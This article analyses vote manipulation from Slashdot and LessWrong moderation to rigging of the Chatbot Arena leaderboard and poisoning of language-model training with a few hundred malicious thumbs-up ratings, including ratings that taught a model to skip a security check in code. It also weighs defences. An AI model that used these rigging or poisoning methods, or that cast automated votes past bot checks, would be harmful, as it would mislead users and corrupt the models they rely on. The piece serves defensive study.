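A developer who wants a model to rank higher can also fake votes instead of tuning the model. Slashdot appointed 400 moderators in March 1999 and had trouble with dishonest ones within days. Some of its rules date from that week.

### Rules against cheating

When CmdrTaco threw out the first 15 or so moderators, he also announced that moderators could not rate their own comments or rate the same comment twice in a row. His announcement mixed new rules with clarifications, so we can't tell how many moderators had been doing either.

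The second rule, read literally, still allowed two friends to take turns voting on the same comment. The maximum score limited the benefit, because an ordinary comment reached it after four upvotes.

Other rules were meant to prevent cheating before anyone tried it. CmdrTaco refused to refund moderators' points so that nobody could act like Bob, a hypothetical moderator who keeps posting in dead discussions to get his points back.

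Readers who spotted an unfair vote could report it. In his guidelines, CmdrTaco wrote that he sometimes agreed and revoked the moderator's access, but usually disagreed and took no action. Several readers wanted more. In the March 1999 thread, one suggested identifying each moderator by number, so that people could track abuse without learning names, and another wanted the names shown too.

Slashdot added metamoderation that September instead, but a numbered list would have exposed grudges better. A metamoderator who sees one harsh downvote can't tell whether the same moderator has cast fifty more against the same person.

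Staff could also punish users quickly with Open Source Development Network's *modslap* (2001), a short program that took a list of user numbers, reduced each user's points to zero and set their karma to the site's value for bad karma. Because of the low karma, these users also lost future turns as moderators, and their own comments started with lower scores.

### Hundreds of votes against one person

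The discussion site LessWrong had a clear case of grudge voting in 2014. Kaj_Sotala, in *[meta] Policy for dealing with users suspected/guilty of mass-downvote harassment*, published a message in which one of the site's developers reported that a user had cast hundreds of downvotes against another, covering more than half of the target's comments. The target's next most frequent downvoter had cast 15.

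LessWrong limited downvotes to four for each point of karma. A commenter calculated that someone who earned 10 karma a month could cast 480 downvotes after a year. The limit applied only to a user's total downvotes, so they could cast all 480 against one person.

Slashdot's small vote allowance would have made this much slower. The median moderator in 2003 cast seven votes in two months, and at that rate 300 downvotes would have taken about seven years. The busiest ordinary moderator could have done it in under four months.

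Some LessWrong users defended mass downvoting. One argued that people who had earned their downvotes should be free to use them, and that anyone who objected should change the limit. The same user suggested a separate limit on votes against any one person, which seems to me the best idea in the thread. One target, who had lost ten points a day for months, was fairly sure the downvoting had driven at least a few people off the site.

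The developer's options ranged from asking the voter for an explanation to banning them. One was to give the target some karma, which would restore the person's standing but leave the individual comments in the wrong order. Upvoting each affected comment would fix both the standing and the order. On 3 July 2014 a moderator announced a ban for mass-downvote harassment, presumably in the same case.

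### What 1% of the moderators could do

We can't tell from Slashdot's logs how many moderators were working together, but we can estimate how many votes a secret group could have cast. Lampe and Resnick counted 24,069 moderators and 293,608 votes in two months. If one group controlled 1% of the moderators, or about 240 accounts, and those accounts cast 1% of the votes, the group would have cast about 2,940 votes.

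Raising a comment from 1 to 4 takes three upvotes, so the group could promote about 980 comments, equal to nearly 3% of the 35,430 that finished at 4 or 5. The group could do more damage with downvotes, because two are enough to take a comment from 1 to −1. It could bury about 1,470 comments, equal to nearly 7% of those that finished at −1.

These figures assume that every comment starts at 1, that the group wastes no votes, and that nobody votes against it. They also assume that the group's accounts get an average share of turns. In practice the group would achieve less, unless it was unusually good at getting points.

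A reader in the March 1999 thread had suggested requiring moderators to cast at least two upvotes for every downvote. The group would then have to use two-thirds of its votes as upvotes, and could bury only about 490 comments. But the rule would also have made it harder for honest moderators to deal with floods of junk.

The group would be far more dangerous if it targeted a single comment. Its 2,940 votes amount to 588 turns of five points each. If each turn lasts the full three days and the group spends every point, about 29 of its accounts hold points at any time. Two of those accounts could lower a comment from 1 to −1, and four could raise it from 1 to 5.

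Even 20 accounts would often be enough. On the same assumptions, each has a 12% chance of holding points at any given moment, so the chance that at least two hold them is about 71%. Other moderators could reverse the dishonest votes, but they reversed fewer than half of the votes that metamoderators judged unfair.

A small group might even have been able to silence someone for a while. According to Slashdot's help page, the software temporarily bans a user if moderators vote down their comments several times in a short span. The rule is meant for trolls, but the software can't detect whether those moderators are acting together.

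The lottery and the five-point allowance limited a group's share of all votes but did little to protect an individual comment from that group. A system for rating AI output would have the same weakness if it limited only each person's total number of ratings.

### Rigging the Arena rankings

Arena hides model names to stop people from voting for a favourite, but models have recognisable styles. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) found that simple software could usually identify a chosen model's answers from their word choice with more than 95% accuracy. A cheat could use such software to vote for that model whenever it appeared.

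The researchers added such votes to an offline copy of the site, using about 1.7 million real votes. These are some of the results.

| Change in rank | Dishonest votes needed | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

They write that moving a model by one place takes fewer than 1,000 votes, but two of the eight one-place moves among the top five models needed more, one of them 3,125. These are still small numbers for a site that had collected millions of votes.

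The number of prompts is the bigger obstacle. The site chooses which models appear, so the cheat has to submit about 65 prompts for each useful vote. Limits on how often people can use the site would slow the cheat down a lot.

A cheat can improve a model's ranking even by voting in matchups that don't include it. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, point out that the Bradley–Terry formula fits all the scores together, so a vote between any two models can affect a third. For example, if a rival earned its high score partly by beating model M, dishonest votes against M make those wins count for less, and the rival's score falls.

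In their simulations, 20,000 dishonest votes of this kind raised a model by about ten places, while the simpler method raised it by four. The abstract mentions "hundreds of" votes, which are enough for smaller changes. In several of the tests the model started in about 92nd place out of 129, and a rise from there would impress few customers. But honest votes gave little protection. When other users added 100,000, the model lost only about one of the places it had gained.

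Careless voters can distort the rankings too. Zhao and colleagues took 55,000 Arena votes and replaced 10% of them with random choices. One of the three models they followed rose by five places and another fell by five. The three models together appeared in less than a tenth of the data, so their ranks were easy to disturb. Ten percent is also a lot of bad votes, though nobody knows what share of Arena's visitors click at random.

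None of these experiments put false votes for a favourite into the real rankings. At the time of the first study, Arena said it knew of no attempts to manipulate its rankings. I don't find this very reassuring, because a competent cheat's votes would look honest.

### Arena's defences

LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, which the company has since replaced, listed Sybil attacks, in which one person pretends to be many, as a concern. The policy promised statistical checks and an optional login. By early 2025 the site had bot protection, usage limits and a way to detect suspicious users, and it was adding logins and another bot check.

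Arena's April 2026 policy describes how the company tests and lists models but doesn't mention safeguards against fraud, perhaps because the company would rather not tell cheats what it looks for. The policy requires at least 1,000 votes before a model joins the ranking, which is a fairly low threshold.

Suppose a new model has won half of 1,000 votes against evenly matched opponents. A hundred false wins would bring it to 600 out of 1,100, adding about 32 points to its Arena score. If it had already collected 20,000 honest votes, the same hundred false wins would add less than 2 points. New models are therefore the easiest to promote dishonestly, and their developers are the ones who most want a good score. Zhao and colleagues warn that the site may also show new models more often while it collects votes, so a cheat would need less time.

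A change Arena made in 2026 may help a little against dishonest votes. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the site has been turning 10% of ordinary chats into battles since March, and in May it began counting those votes. This is a bit like Slashdot's lottery, since people who came to chat can't choose when they will get a vote. But votes from ordinary battles still count, so a cheat can keep using those.

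In June, Arena also launched a ranking of AI agents based on signs such as file downloads and repeated attempts, not just votes. These signs are harder to fake than votes, although software can also download files.

Arena's openness makes the problem harder. It publishes its ranking method and some of its data so that outsiders can check the results, but Min and colleagues' most effective rigging method used past votes to work out which new ones would help most. Publishing the data still seems right, since secrecy would also make it harder to catch Arena's own mistakes. Delaying its release would be a reasonable compromise.

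### Two hundred bad ratings

A false vote on Arena can mislead people about which model is best, but it doesn't change the models unless a developer trains on it. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of training on dishonest ratings. It simulated a user who could only write prompts and press thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

In each of their main experiments, they used the KTO method to train Zephyr-7B, a small open model, on 2,000 rated answers. Two hundred of the ratings favoured something false or harmful, and the other 1,800 came from an ordinary public dataset.

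One set of ratings promoted the idea that an imaginary animal called a "wag" was real. When the researchers asked the model to choose between a true statement and a false one, it chose the false one 5% of the time before training and 51% or 65% of the time afterwards, depending on how the user had worded the prompts. For false financial news, the figure rose from 34% to 81%.

But when the researchers asked what a wag was, the model answered from what it had learned before. False news didn't carry over to open questions either. With 10,000 ratings, half of them malicious, the false answers appeared 16% of the time. So a few hundred ratings could teach the model to pick a falsehood from a list, but that falls well short of making it tell users the falsehood.

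The result for computer code is more worrying. The malicious ratings favoured programs that skip a standard security check when they connect to a website, and 200 such ratings out of 2,000 were enough to make the model leave out the check in 60% of its answers to open requests. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to strengthen a habit the model already has than to give it a new belief. That seems plausible, since a large body of training code includes plenty of bad code.

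They also tested whether honest ratings would dilute the bad ones. With 100 malicious ratings about financial news and 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time. General knowledge scores hardly changed in any of the main tests, so a company that checked only those scores would probably miss the problem.

DPO had some effect, but a far smaller one than KTO, although the paper calls the two "comparable". With DPO, the model chose the false statement about 11% of the time and repeated it in 5% of its open answers, compared with 65% for KTO.

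There are other reasons not to conclude that 200 people could reprogram ChatGPT. The models had only about seven billion parameters, and the researchers couldn't test the filters that commercial developers use. The largest training sets contained around 10,000 ratings, while a popular chatbot may collect millions. Developers may also mix user ratings with other rewards, as OpenAI did for GPT-4o.

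### Why the honest majority doesn't help

The malicious ratings made up 10% of the total, but they were the only ratings of answers about wags. This is probably why the honest ratings, which were about other subjects, didn't dilute them.

Slashdot had a similar weakness, in that a group with 1% of all votes could supply every vote on an obscure comment. Arena is better protected against this, because honest visitors keep voting on the same models a cheat is trying to promote.

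On Slashdot, though, another moderator could raise the score of a comment that the group had voted down. Someone who gets an insecure program from a chatbot can't see the ratings used to train it, and may not know enough to object to the program. Even if they press thumbs-down, their vote can't change the model until the company trains it again. The company would then have to find the bad ratings and retrain without them, or collect enough good examples to correct the behavior.

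### Making cheating expensive

The 2025 study of Arena compares defences by how much they add to the cost of cheating. If a cheat needs *N* prompts and each account allows *m*, the cost is roughly

(*N*/*m*) × cost of an account + *N* × cost of a prompt + cost of the detection software.

With no defences, the researchers put the total at about $440, nearly all of it for building the software that recognises models.

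**Vote caps** raise the number of accounts a cheat needs. In the simulation, moving a model from second to first took 45,000 prompts. With a cap of 50 prompts a day per account, a cheat could send that many in a month with 30 accounts, which are easy to get if each requires only an email address. Caps therefore work best when accounts are hard to get.

Slashdot's cap was much tighter, but it also greatly reduced how much honest people could contribute. For AI ratings, I would add a looser cap on how many times one person can rate answers on the same narrow subject. Such a cap would have made both the LessWrong grudge and the wag experiment harder to carry out.

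Account age rules like Slashdot's stop people who open accounts in the heat of an argument, but not someone who plans ahead or already has an old account, as the blogger who gamed Slashdot's karma did.

Identity checks, such as requiring a phone number, make each account more expensive. They also put off some honest raters and may change what the others are willing to ask, which matters for a chatbot because people discuss their health and marriages with it. A rich cheat can still hire real people who have their own phone numbers, and the researchers admit this would be almost impossible to prevent.

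They also suggest counting only votes on prompts that nobody has used before. The cheat would have to prepare each new prompt separately, at an estimated $2.20 each, so 45,000 prompts would cost about $99,000 instead of $440. But this wouldn't deter a developer promoting its own model, because the developer can plant a hidden signal in the model's text and recognise it at once.

**Anomaly detection** looks for people who vote differently from everyone else. The test in the 2025 study flags a voter if fewer than 1% of ordinary users would have a voting record that unusual. On a site with a million honest voters, it would wrongly flag about 10,000 of them.

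This method catches careless cheats, but a careful one can avoid detection by copying the public ranking on every vote except those they want to influence. The researchers found that publishing slightly altered scores would expose people who copied them, but the alterations would also make the ranking less accurate for everyone else.

Min and colleagues also tested several checks. Suspending people who repeatedly gave the same response removed 80% of the gain from the crudest method of dishonest voting. Their better method was harder to stop. When about a fifth of its votes imitated normal ones, the detection rate fell to 20%, and the method lost less than 15% of its effect.

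They also tried discarding surprising results, such as a win for a model that past votes gave less than a 30% chance, but cheats still gained six or seven places. I think this filter is also a bad idea because it discards honest votes. If model A normally beats model B 75% of the time, the filter throws out every honest vote for B over A, and A appears to win every contest that isn't a tie.

### Holding ratings back

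A company that stores its ratings and checks them before training could easily miss malicious ones if it checked a random sample. If a million ratings included 200 malicious ones on the same subject, a random sample of 1,000 would have an 18% chance of including at least one, and a reviewer might not recognise it. Sorting the ratings by subject would group all 200 together. The company could start with subjects where a few accounts supplied most of the ratings, just as LessWrong's developer compared the main downvoter with the next one.

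If a subject looks suspicious, the company can check its highly rated answers against known facts or run the code through a security scanner. It can also train two small models, one with the suspect ratings and one without, and compare their answers. This test is cheaper than repairing a released model. It should include open questions on the same subject, since Hillel and colleagues found that open and multiple-choice questions could give quite different results.

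This won't catch a group patient enough to spread its ratings over many accounts and mix them with honest ones. It also won't help when a subject's few ratings all come from one person, who may be the only expert using the chatbot. The company can't tell from those ratings whether the claim is true, so it needs to check.

### Raters that aren't people

Software can cast votes as well. On 13 October 2024, Zhao and colleagues ran a program that submitted 100 prompts to the live Arena site and voted on the answers. The program got past both of the site's bot checks. It voted "tie" every time to avoid contaminating the data. Arena may have removed the votes later, so the test doesn't show that they would have counted.

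That program was simple. An AI agent could write varied prompts, read both answers and usually vote as a sensible person would, voting dishonestly only in the few cases that matter. Checks based on behaviour would then have little to detect. Hiring a crowd of people to vote was always possible but expensive, and agents could do the same work much more cheaply.

Even agents that followed the instructions honestly could distort the results, because AI judges tend to prefer their own answers. A thousand accounts run by the same model could favour that model without anyone intending it.

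In 2003, few people would have had the patience to keep 240 Slashdot accounts active, follow the site regularly and avoid negative karma on each account. Agents could now do all of this, including writing comments that earn karma. A company that copied Slashdot's entry tests today would also need proof that each account belonged to a different person.
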